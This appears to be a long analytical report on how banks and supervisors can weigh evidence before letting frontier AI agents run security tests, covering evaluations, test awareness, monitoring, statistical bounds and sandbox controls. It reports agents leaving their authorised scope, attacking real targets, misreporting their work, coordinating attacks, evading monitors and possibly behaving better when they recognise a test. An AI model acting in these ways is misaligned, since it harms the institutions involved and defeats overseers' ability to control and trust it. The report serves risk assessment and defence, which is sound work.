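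A good propensity evaluation therefore records actions and includes tasks with no permitted solution, since agents in the 2026 incidents mostly misbehaved when they were stuck. A reviewer should ask how many such tasks the evaluation included. AISI's evaluation does well on this point, but it covers only one type of misconduct in one type of task, so a bank can learn little from it about whether an agent would, for example, overload a fragile server.

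### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Propensity evidence has stopped at least one release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but said on 28 September that it had shelved the model after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always accurately report what it had done, and tended to exceed its authorised task without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned to external tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

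The model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (NDTV Profit, *GPT-6.1 Astra*). Jain said it was hard to train an agent to push through obstacles and still respect its limits. A bank faces the same trade-off, because persistence makes an agent good at finding flaws.

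The finding is more credible than a favourable one would have been, because OpenAI gave up a product launch because of it. It is a weak precedent for a regulator, since the press reports give no failure rate, number of runs or threshold. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, with filters designed to block the attacks AISI saw, so the shelving doesn't show how much out-of-scope behaviour OpenAI will accept. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. A bank that is offered this model should ask for its results on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed.

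### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness can lower the measured rate of misconduct if the model recognises that its conduct is being tested, or raise it if the model thinks its targets are simulated.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) measured how often GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, showed signs of awareness that it was being tested. These signs appeared roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment evaluations, which test a model's conduct, as in real use. In simulated deployments, which imitate real use, all three measures of awareness were within 2.6 times their real-world level. Simulation probably helps less with a bank's security test, because developers have few records of such work to imitate.

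AISI's most encouraging results are hard to interpret because the models may have recognised that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, while Anthropic's more recent models did so much more often. Across the same models, attempted attacks fell from 60 percent to almost none. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the fall is due to better behaviour and how much is due to models getting better at spotting the test. A British bank hoping to use Mythos 5.1 has a government result of 0.3 percent, but should treat it as provisional.

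A model may be aware that it is being tested even if it never says so. When researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified the exercise as an alignment test 45 percent of the time.

AISI's result for Astra may err in the other direction, because Astra might attack less often on a network it believed to be real. In 89 percent of runs, its reasoning correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24 percent for Sol and less than 10 percent for every other model. Souly and colleagues reply that Astra sometimes attacked targets it had described as probably real, and that some of its evidence for a simulation was wrong. In one case it called a 64-character code fake because it had counted 63 characters. They also argue that leaving the scope is disobedience whether or not the surroundings are real.

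Their reply is convincing evidence that Astra will break scope, but it doesn't show that 29.2 percent is a good estimate of how often it would do so at a bank. The bank still can't dismiss the figure, because an isolated copy of a payment system is also a kind of simulation. An agent that is less careful when it thinks nothing is real, as Mythos 5 was when it published its malicious package, might also be less careful in the copy.

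A developer should be able to say how often the model mentioned being tested and whether it behaved differently in those runs. If the developer never checked, the model's good results deserve little weight.

### Safeguard tests

In a safeguard test, specialists try to get round a model's refusals and filters and record how long it takes. AISI's testers look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works in general. Over one model generation, the time they needed rose from minutes to several hours, roughly 40-fold, according to the British government's December 2025 summary of AISI's work (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). But the testers could still bypass every system in some way.

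These results mainly concern deliberate misuse, such as a thief with a bank employee's login using the model to attack other companies. The same filters may also stop an agent that goes beyond its task without being told to. AISI thinks OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked much of what Astra did in its simulations.

The version a bank receives may not have those filters. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports that, after the Zero Energy results, OpenAI pointed out that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released GPT-6.2 Astra had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber work. Wider access requires an additional security review. A bank that passes this review to get more help with exploits may receive a version closer to the one AISI tested.

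Monitoring, in which software or people check what the model is doing, also needs testing against a model that misleads. According to Campus Technology, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors during simulated sabotage when researchers told it to. A model may also mislead a monitor without being told to hide anything. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with bad arguments that the target was simulated, which Järviniemi and colleagues call "motivated reasoning". A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept these arguments. For this reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in the company's own incident.

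The most revealing question about a safeguard test is which of the tested safeguards will be switched on for the bank.

### System cards, risk reports and records of use

System cards and risk reports, in which a developer assesses the dangers of its own models, are the easiest evidence to obtain. They show what the developer looked for and what it is willing to claim in public. Much of this information is useful. For example, OpenAI says Astra is much harder than Sol to hijack with instructions hidden in the material it reads, and less likely to make unauthorised transactions, both of which matter for an operational trial.

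However, the developer chooses what to include, and shorter documents tend to be more selective. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra left out independent findings that conflicted with its description of the model as better behaved, while the full system card included them, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The card was also soon out of date, because its results came from an early version of AISI's evaluation, which AISI later made more realistic. A reviewer should ask the developer what it has learned about the model since publication and which unfavourable results it left out.

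Records of earlier use avoid some of the problems with tests, because a model doing real work has less reason to suspect that it is being tested. These records are the strongest evidence when they show a failure. AISI built its evaluation after its own 122 runs on the live internet had gone wrong. The simulations put Mythos 5 well above Sol, as the real runs had. That agreement is some reason to trust the method, though AISI had designed the scenarios to resemble the incident.

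A clean record is harder to use, because uneventful coding sessions are weak evidence of how a model will act when it searches for flaws and finds none. A record of past failures also can't reveal the next kind of failure. AISI calls detecting misconduct that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question" (quoted by Help Net Security). A reviewer should find out how many of the recorded tasks resembled the bank's. The reviewer should also find out whether anyone was checking for out-of-scope actions at the time, because Anthropic had records of its own incidents for months before anyone looked at them.

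### The case against relying on behaviour

Some researchers doubt that better tests of behaviour can solve these problems. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, note that laws and official guidelines increasingly expect evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, won't escape control and has limited ability to cause a catastrophe. But testers mostly see what the model writes and does. A model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that has no such objective, so testers can't tell them apart, however many good results they collect.

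They use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access needed to verify such claims and the access outside testers have. In their study of 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, they judge that outsiders with better access could partly verify the claims behind the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models. They think California's law presumes access that no independent tester now has. Their ratings involve a good deal of judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 documents against the primary legal text.

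AISI's results for the newer Anthropic models illustrate this argument. AISI had the models' full written reasoning and large numbers of runs, but still couldn't tell whether the models were behaving better or had become better at recognising the test.

But the paper's argument is narrower than its title suggests. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present and can support limited claims, such as a bound on bias. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits their view, because behavioural tests found a real problem. The payments bank claims that an out-of-scope action will occur in at most 1 run in 1,000. People can count such actions, so the bank doesn't have to prove that the model has no hidden objective. It would need that proof only if it relied on the model being trustworthy instead of on controls, which Seth and Sankarapu agree can limit the risk as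 long as they work.

They want developers to add evidence from inside the model, of three kinds:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts, for example, whether an answer is deceptive.
- Activation patching changes parts of that activity to see which of them produce a behaviour.
- A before-and-after comparison checks whether a safety feature appeared during safety training.

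An independent tester would repeat the work inside secure hardware and publish the outcome even if it failed.

In one promising early experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. But if only 10 answers in 10,000 were deceptive, such a probe would raise about 100 false alarms to catch those 10. Seth and Sankarapu also concede that a probe can give repeatable results without having found the real cause of a behaviour. They think secure hardware can currently handle this work for models with up to about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They consider the full set of checks not yet feasible for the largest models, so no bank could have required it for those models in 2026.

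### What deeper audits would add

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside auditors access to non-public information, such as the model's internals, its training process, management records and interviews with staff. The auditors would examine the company as a whole as well as individual models, and each conclusion would lapse when its assumptions no longer held.

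The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is the best current practice, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's claims and look at risks across the company. Level 4 is meant to rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading developers, and say that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

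This answers only part of Seth and Sankarapu's objection, because an audit of the company's honesty would not rule out deception by the model. The auditors might confirm that Anthropic reported every test of Mythos 5.1 honestly and still not know whether the model had recognised that it was being tested.

Deeper access would nevertheless help with that problem. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training which rewarded finishing tasks contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour, but they didn't have enough information about its training to check. An auditor with that information could find out whether a developer had trained its later models on scenarios much like AISI's. If so, a score near zero might reflect practice on the test, and the auditor could try unfamiliar scenarios. Good evidence also commonly misleads because the tested version isn't the one on offer, or because the developer has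 withheld bad results. An auditor could check for both without having to work out what the model is thinking.

Who pays the auditor also matters. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can now strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from choosing auditors for their leniency, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain from a larger market for audits, though that doesn't make the safeguards less sensible.

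An auditor can depend on a developer for more than payment. METR's inquiry at OpenAI was unpaid and AISI's tests were publicly funded, but both depended on terms or access that the developer controlled. A reviewer should ask who chose the auditor, what the auditor could not see, and who could change or block the report. Even an independent audit adds almost nothing if it leaves out the model version or the risk in the bank's request.

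### An order of weight

For a security test at a bank, evidence about the model should count in roughly this order:

1. **Documented misconduct by the same model.** One good record of an attack refutes a claim that the model would never do such a thing. A case against a real target counts for more than one in a simulation.
2. **Successes in capability evaluations.** An agent either took control of the network or it did not, so the result needs little interpretation. The bank can use it to decide how strong the site's barriers must be.
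3. **Propensity evaluations by an AI security institute.** These come closest to measuring what the bank's claim is about, especially if they use its harness and instructions. They rank below capability successes because evaluation awareness can move the result either way.
4. **Audits of the developer's evidence.** An audit makes the developer's own results more believable but can't supply tests that the developer never ran.
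5. **Clean records of ordinary use.** The model had little reason to suspect a test, but its work probably had little in common with a search for flaws.
6. **Safeguard tests.** These count only for safeguards that will stay on, and mostly concern deliberate misuse.
7. **Failures in capability evaluations.** A larger budget or better tools might have turned them into successes.
8. **Developer's claims without run counts, settings or transcripts.** Nobody outside the company can check them, so their main use is to tell the bank which documents to request.

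For an operational trial, clean records of similar work should move up to third place. A bank that wants an agent to match payments can learn a lot from how the same version of the agent handled thousands of similar tasks with the same permissions, if someone checked the logs.

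## Working out how many clean test runs are enough

Suppose a developer tells the payments bank that its model took no out-of-scope action in 200 test runs. Under the bank's claim, such an action occurs in at most 1 run in 1,000. A model with twice that rate would still have a 67 percent chance of completing 200 runs without one, and a model with ten times that rate would have a 13 percent chance. So these 200 clean runs are weak support for the claim, and the bank can calculate how many more it needs.

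### From a clean record to an upper bound

If the chance of an out-of-scope action in any one run is p, the chance that the run is clean is 1 − p. If the runs are independent, meaning the outcome of one does not affect the others, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n.

A high value of p would make a long clean record very unlikely. By convention, testers reject any value that would have produced the record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value that survives is the one for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives:

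p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. For large n it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Solving the same equation for n gives the number of clean runs needed to support a claimed upper bound.

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
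|---|---|---|
| Below 5% (1 in 20) | 59 | 90 |
| Below 1% (1 in 100) | 299 | 459 |
| Below 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Below 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The payments bank needs 2,995 clean runs. If each took as long and cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range (15.4 hours and $168), the whole test would take 19 days with 100 agents working at once and cost about $500,000, which a developer could afford.

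The 95 percent means that a model that exceeds the limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. Once a model has passed, its chance of being within the limit also depends on how likely it was to be within the limit before the test, so that chance isn't necessarily 95 percent.

Researchers already use this arithmetic to plan tests of AI systems. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on computer networks, calls for a few hundred runs in each condition before claiming that damage occurs less than 1 percent of the time. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing systems trained by trial and error, accepts 90 percent confidence in its main example, so about 45 clean runs are enough for a limit of 5 percent.

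A regulator might want more than 95 percent confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, bases the standard on how harmful a wrong decision would be. For example, a regulator might think that approving an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one and, before testing, consider failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 equally likely. Kaur calculates that this regulator should ask for 9,204 clean runs. Kaur works for the research lab of APIsec, a security company, but anyone can check the calculation.

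If one run contains an out-of-scope action, the bank needs about 4,740 runs in total to support the same limit, and if two do, it needs about 6,300. The bank should decide how to handle failures before the test begins, because a tester who keeps adding runs until the bound looks acceptable, or who drops a failure as atypical, no longer has a 95 percent bound.

### A limit for all the banks together

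If the rate of out-of-scope actions is exactly 1 in 1,000 runs, the payments bank has an 18 percent chance of at least one in its 200 runs. If 40 banks each do the same, they should expect about eight across their 8,000 runs, and the chance of at least one is above 99.9 percent. The supervisor would therefore almost certainly have an incident to deal with even if every bank kept to its own limit.

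Aviation has a similar problem and sets its limits with the whole fleet in mind. Critical systems on airliners must usually have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this still leaves about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

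The tolerance for AI tests should likewise cover all institutions together. A supervisor can decide how much risk the financial system should bear from the whole programme, then divide it by the planned number of runs. If the supervisor will accept only a 5 percent chance of any out-of-scope action in 8,000 runs, the limit for each run is about 1 in 156,000. Demonstrating that would take about 467,000 clean runs, which would cost $78 million at the Zero Energy price.

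Nobody is likely to spend that much to rule out a stray web request. The supervisor could accept a few minor incidents and keep the strict limit for harm to live payments. It could also reduce the number of runs, since 40 banks that use the same settlement software don't all need to search it for the same flaws. An individual bank can't make these choices because it doesn't know how many others are testing, but the supervisor can ask its banks, and the developer knows who has access.

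The 99.9 percent figure assumes that the banks' runs are independent, which they would not be if all 40 used the same model. A common cause, such as a product they all run that confuses the agent, would make incidents more likely to cluster. The expected number would still be eight, but eight banks having incidents in the same week is worse for the financial system than eight spread over a year.

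### The interval around 10 affected runs in 122

The same kind of reasoning applies when some runs have failed. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2 percent. Wilson's method, a standard way to put an interval around a proportion when failures are few, uses the observed proportion q, the number of runs n and a constant z, which is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence:

(q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

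For 10 in 122, the interval is about 4.5 to 14.4 percent. But the 122 runs involved seven models, whose results differed a great deal.

| Model | Affected runs | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models combined | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven models | 10 of 122 | 8% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

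The combined rate is too low for Mythos 5 and probably too high for most of the others. Even the separate intervals are likely too narrow, because the runs weren't fully independent.

A bank can't assume that any of these figures will hold on its own site. AISI ran the challenge with the internet on, the cyber filters off and some faulty prompts, and it hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit how they used the internet. A bank that wrote a strict scope and disconnected the network should see fewer out-of-scope actions. But the bank's code may contain no flaw that the agent can find, and a run on it may last longer, either of which could lead to more. AISI writes that it "cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in different contexts".

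Even the lower end of the interval for the 122 runs is roughly 1,000 times higher than Anthropic's rate of one harmful run in 23,500. Chance can't explain a gap that large, so it must come from differences in the conditions and in what each review counted.

### Records that are worth less than they seem

The formula requires a count of independent runs, which published results often don't include. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines several zero or near-zero results from developers. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks and gave the model 30 attempts at each, while a report on Gemini allowed between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the difficulty. None of these numbers can be used directly as n. A reported rate of "0%" may also include some failures, since 4 failures in 1,000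 runs round to 0%.

Kaur looked at nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result with exact figures for both the harmful cases and the total. None of the documents explained how similar the runs were to each other.

That resemblance can greatly reduce the value of a record. Suppose the developer's 3,000 clean runs come from 120 tasks that the model attempted 25 times each. If the model behaves well on a task once, it will probably do so again, so the repeats add less evidence than new tasks would. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per task and r measures how alike those runs are, from 0 to 1. If r is only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the 3,000 runs count as only about 880 independent runs and the bound rises from 0.10 to 0.34 percent. If the repeats always came out the same, the 3,000 runs would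 count as only 120 and the bound would be 2.5 percent. Kaur warns that this correction is approximate, but it shows why the bank should ask how many different tasks the developer used.

A human tester who sends a model 100 messages, choosing each one based on the last reply, has also completed one trial, not 100.

When a developer changes its model, the safe course is to start the count of clean runs again. Littlewood and Strigini wrote about programmers who repair a fault and then want credit for all their earlier testing. A repair can introduce a new and possibly worse fault, and the only direct evidence that it hasn't is a long period of running the repaired program without failure. The same is true when a developer retrains its model after an incident. A new version can be worse than the old one, as GPT-6.1 Astra was at staying in scope. The earlier version's runs are still some evidence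 about the new one, but the formula can't be used to calculate how much.

Test tasks may also differ from the bank's work. A model might leave its scope in 1 of every 50 runs in which it finds no flaw, and never in other runs. If every task in the developer's 3,000 runs contains a flaw that the model can find, the record will be perfect and the bound will be 0.10 percent. If the payments bank then uses the model for 200 runs and it finds nothing in half of them, the chance of at least one out-of-scope action is 87 percent. The developer's arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to tasks like the ones it tested. Kaur argues that without some reason to think the test resembles real use, a clean record places no upper limit on the rate in real use.

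The bank might also discount runs in which the model's output mentions that it is being tested. If that happened in 20 percent of the 3,000 runs, 2,400 would remain, and the bound would rise only from 0.10 to 0.125 percent. If the bank discounted 45 percent, the share of runs in which Mythos 5 later identified one exercise as an alignment test, the bound would still be only about 0.18 percent.

These small changes could falsely reassure the bank. Discounting allows for having fewer useful runs, but it assumes that the model behaved in the remaining runs as it would in real use. If the model recognised all 3,000 runs as tests without showing any sign of it, and would behave differently on a real network, then none of the runs are useful and the bank has no bound on what the model would do there.

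### Escapes that take several steps

Some harms, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, require an agent to succeed at several steps in turn. Agents rarely complete every step, so testers sometimes divide the task into steps, start the agent at each one and see whether it gets any further.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a clean record from such tests can show. In one example, the task has four steps and the agent fails all ten of its attempts at each. The testers want 97.5 percent confidence that the agent has at most a 1 percent chance of completing the task within a given number of attempts, counting each try at a single step as one attempt. The record supports that claim for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

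The difference is so large because an agent that has to start again after a failure needs four successes in a row, while one that keeps its progress can succeed at the steps one at a time, with failures in between. If each step succeeds with a small probability p, the chance of finishing within B attempts is roughly B × p⁴ for the first agent and (Bp)⁴/24 for the second. The second figure is far larger when there are many attempts.

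A bank can use this result even if it never runs such a test. Any password, file or account that survives from one run to the next can let later agents keep earlier progress, so a poor reset procedure makes the developer's clean record much weaker evidence. The calculation also assumes that the agent, whatever it has learned along the way, is never more likely to succeed at a step in real use than from the testers' prepared starting point. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't check this assumption.

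### The limits of testing

The upper bound shows how high the failure rate could be. A bank may care more about the chance that next month's runs will all be clean. To calculate that, it needs a Bayesian method, which starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it using the test results.

The simplest starting point is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely before testing. After n clean runs, the chance that the next m are also clean is then (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). When m equals n, the answer is only just above one half. A bank that has seen 3,000 clean runs and knows nothing else can expect:

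- a 94 percent chance that the next 200 runs are clean
- a 50 percent chance that the next 3,000 are clean
- a 27 percent chance that the next 8,000, the total for all 40 banks, are clean.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion for software that runs continuously. If a program has worked for 1,000 hours without failing, and the observer has no other information, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. To expect a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to see the program run for a billion hours without failing.

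One objection is that a uniform prior is too pessimistic, since few people would expect a well-trained model to leave its scope half the time on average. A bank can allow for this by counting its other evidence as some number of extra clean runs. But if it has seen only 3,000 clean runs, that evidence would have to count as about 149,000 more before the bank could be 95 percent sure that the next 8,000 will be clean. Nearly all of its confidence would then come from what it believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini accept strong prior beliefs if they have a scientific foundation, but found that people in software engineering rarely had such a foundation.

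In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a flight system that may fail no more than once in a billion 10-hour flights. Engineers testing one copy of a system that only just met this standard would wait on average more than a million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, also recognises that such high reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing.

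AI agents are in some ways easier to test than aircraft. A developer can run thousands of copies for much less than it costs to build flight computers, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 is modest by aviation's standards. But showing that an agent meets a limit of 1 in a million for interrupting live payments would take about 3 million clean runs and cost about $500 million at the Zero Energy price. Those runs would also have to resemble work on a real bank's network. Testing is therefore a practical way to support the payments bank's main claim, but not its much stricter claim about live payments.

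### What else can support the claim

Better-chosen tests can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Kaur recommends a positive control, meaning a run of the same test on a model already known to misbehave. If good and bad models pass a test equally often, repeating it adds no evidence. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs of one propensity evaluation. A new model that behaved as badly would have less than a 3 percent chance of staying clean in four independent runs. Four clean runs are therefore enough to show that the new model does not behave as badly as Mythos 5 in those scenarios, unless it recognised the test, but they don't show that it meets a limit of 1 in 1,000.

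The developer's record with earlier models can help a little. Littlewood and Strigini considered an organisation whose methods had succeeded in each of n past projects. If nothing else is known about the chance of success, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer whose last four models all stayed in scope would have a 5 in 6 chance that the fifth does too, if the models were similar enough to compare. Adding a good record to a clean test strengthens the case, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect such combinations to come close to aviation's requirements.

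Limiting the damage is more promising, because it reduces how much the bank has to prove about the agent. *Design for Validation*, a NASA paper, recommends designing a system so that its reliability doesn't directly depend on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. Similarly, under British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s, plant designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence, so they had to add separate safety mechanisms. A bank could set the same kind of limit on how reliably it assumes an agent will behave. If the test site has no physical connection to the payment network, the claim that live payments are safe no longer depends on how many clean runs the developer has.

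Multiplying the failure rates of software barriers gives the correct combined rate only if the barriers fail independently. If the agent tries to leave its scope in 1 run in 1,000 and a monitor misses 1 attempt in 1,000, the chance of an unnoticed attempt is 1 in a million only if the two failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers gave a million inputs to 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that one reason is that some inputs are difficult for every version.

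The same could happen at a bank if the agent's arguments that a target is simulated also convinced the monitor. The bank could test the agent and monitor together, but confirming a failure rate of 1 in a million would again take about 3 million runs. It should therefore give little weight to a figure reached by multiplying the barriers' failure rates, unless the barriers work in very different ways, as a disconnected cable and a human reviewer do.

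Staged use limits the number of runs at risk while the bank learns how the agent behaves on its own site. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one out-of-scope action is 2 percent over 20 runs and 18 percent over 200. Twenty clean runs would hardly change a bound based on 3,000 laboratory runs, but they would be the bank's first direct evidence about its own site. Taken alone, they would put the rate there below about 14 percent. The bank would need 59 clean runs to put it below 5 percent and 299 to put it below 1 percent, which is more than the 200 runs it plans for the whole month.

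## Checking the test site and widening access in stages

Test runs can't show that a model is safe enough to place near live payment systems, so most of the protection has to come from the test site. The bank builds the site and holds nearly all the evidence about it, so a reviewer can ask the bank to demonstrate that the site's controls work, which the bank can rarely do for a model that another company trained.

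By September 2026 the authorities had published some of what British firms had learned from using frontier AI. According to the Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026), the Bank set up a forum in July where systemically important banks and market infrastructures discuss their use of frontier AI for cyber defence. The Bank published a summary of their discussions, *Frontier AI: Harness engineering*, on the same day that the FCA published what firms had told it. Firms told the FCA that the value they got from frontier AI depended more on the harness around the model than on the model itself.

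Both regulators said they were setting no new expectations, so a supervisor can use questions from these documents but can't fault a bank for departing from them. Neither document includes measurements, so they are better evidence of what worries firms than of which controls work. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), through which British financial firms and authorities prepare for disruption, published guidance in June that lists good practice.

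### Targets, isolation and permissions

The bank should first write an inventory of every system, account and network address the agent may touch, and name the owner of each. The Bank of England suggests distinguishing between source code, live networks, realistic test environments, systems that face the internet, and attack simulations carried out by people. Ownership matters because a bank can't authorise an attack on someone else's property. If part of the payment system runs on a cloud provider's machines, the bank needs the provider's written consent. In Britain, unauthorised access to a computer can be a crime under the Computer Misuse Act.

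The inventory may omit systems that the bank has forgotten it owns, so a reviewer can pick ten machines from the site's network traffic and ask the bank to find them in the inventory. Staff should also look up each target's name on the public internet, since one of Anthropic's models attacked a real website that had the same name as its fictional target.

Isolation is difficult when the model runs on the developer's service or in a cloud, because the test site must stay connected to it. The bank can split the harness across two machines. One exchanges text with the model, and the other runs the agent's commands and can connect only to the first, so "offline" here means that commands have no other route out. Some data still leaves the site because the model has to read the results.

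The bank should list everything else that crosses the boundary, such as software updates, backups and the logs it sends to its monitoring staff. An independent team should then try to break out, starting from the agent's machine. The team needs to be at least as skilled as the agent, because a weaker team's failure to escape would be weak evidence that the agent can't. The forum's members generally consider it riskier to place a model directly in a live network, especially with its cyber safeguards removed.

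The harness can also undermine evidence about the model by sending tasks to a different one. The Bank of England describes orchestration layers, software that sends each task to whichever model or tool handles it best. This helps a bank avoid depending on one supplier, but the bank's safety claim covers only one model version, so the evidence doesn't apply to tasks sent to other models. The bank should fix the list of models for the duration of a test and ask vendors of ready-made harnesses which models they use.

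Some harnesses use several specialist agents that check each other's findings, which saves engineers a lot of low-value work. The agents have to communicate to do this, but they can also misuse that contact, as OpenAI's agents did when they used their improvised message board to organise an attack. The bank can let agents exchange findings through a fixed form that staff can read, and block other contact between them.

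Developers expect the bank to handle much of this. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists sandboxing, minimal access rights and monitoring among the controls available to organisations that deploy agents in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). Each agent should also have its own login. OSFI, Canada's bank supervisor, warns in *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* that shared or inherited credentials make it harder to hold anyone accountable.

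Sarah Breeden said in her June speech *Agents of change* (2026) that it is unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for all agent actions. An agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal, according to draft FSB practices summarised in TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The FSB suggests that firms define which actions are prohibited and which need human approval. For a security test, the list of actions that need approval should be short enough for the approver to read each request properly, and the harness should refuse any request that gets no reply.

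### What the model sees and where its findings go

A model finds more weaknesses when it has more information about the bank. Source code, network plans and descriptions of existing defences help it distinguish real weaknesses from theoretical ones. This information would also help an attacker who took over the harness, or an agent trying to leave the test site. The Bank of England calls the decision about what to share a central risk management question and mentions excluding some code repositories, sensitive intellectual property and higher-risk business areas.

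Leaving out some sensitive data has almost no effect on the test. Invented customer records usually work as well as real ones, and a search for software flaws doesn't need working passwords. Old code often contains passwords that programmers left there years ago. Staff should scan the code for them before copying it, remove them from the copy and change them on the live system. A reviewer can ask for the scan's results, though if a bank reports no passwords in 30-year-old code, the scan may not have been thorough.

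The bank should keep the findings away from both the agent's site and its own ordinary email and ticketing systems. But engineers, suppliers and managers all need to know something about a flaw to get it repaired. One compromise is to tell engineers where the flaw is and how to fix it, but let only a few named people open the working exploit. The reviewer should ask the bank to put a fake finding among the stored findings and then show from the logs who opened it. The developer may hold transcripts containing the same material, so the contract should specify how long it keeps them and which of its staff can read them.

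### Monitoring, shutdown and recovery

JPMorgan Chase is one of the few banks to have publicly described its approach to monitoring. Its reply to the FSB describes tracing an agent's tool use, memory access and authorisation decisions, partly to detect when the agent accesses resources it isn't authorised to use. For a test site, the bank should compare these traces with network logs that the agent can't alter.

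Somebody also has to be on duty whenever agents are running, including at night. An agent that starts at nine in the morning and takes 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on the Zero Energy range, will finish after midnight. With dozens of agents, nobody can read everything as it happens, so the bank should choose a few events that are clearly violations, such as any message to an unlisted address, and have the site cut the connection automatically. Staff can then concentrate on ambiguous cases. A reviewer can have someone plant an out-of-scope action at night without warning the people on duty, and time how long they take to respond.

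Britain's NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent quickly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. Programs the agent has started may keep running after the model is disconnected, so a proper shutdown also isolates the machines and cancels the agent's passwords. It preserves the memory and logs for investigators. To test the shutdown, the bank can have the agent start a harmless program that sends a signal every minute, then shut everything down and check that the signal stops. Anyone on duty should be allowed to stop a test, but only a named executive should be able to restart it.

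How the bank recovers depends on the stage of the test. If the agent damages an isolated copy of a system, the bank can wipe the copy and start again. On a live system, the bank needs a backup made before the agent had access and stored out of its reach, and proof that staff have restored from that backup. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, from the Canadian supervisor OSFI, suggests testing recovery under realistic scenarios. A restored system will contain the same flaws, so the bank needs a way to protect it until engineers fix them.

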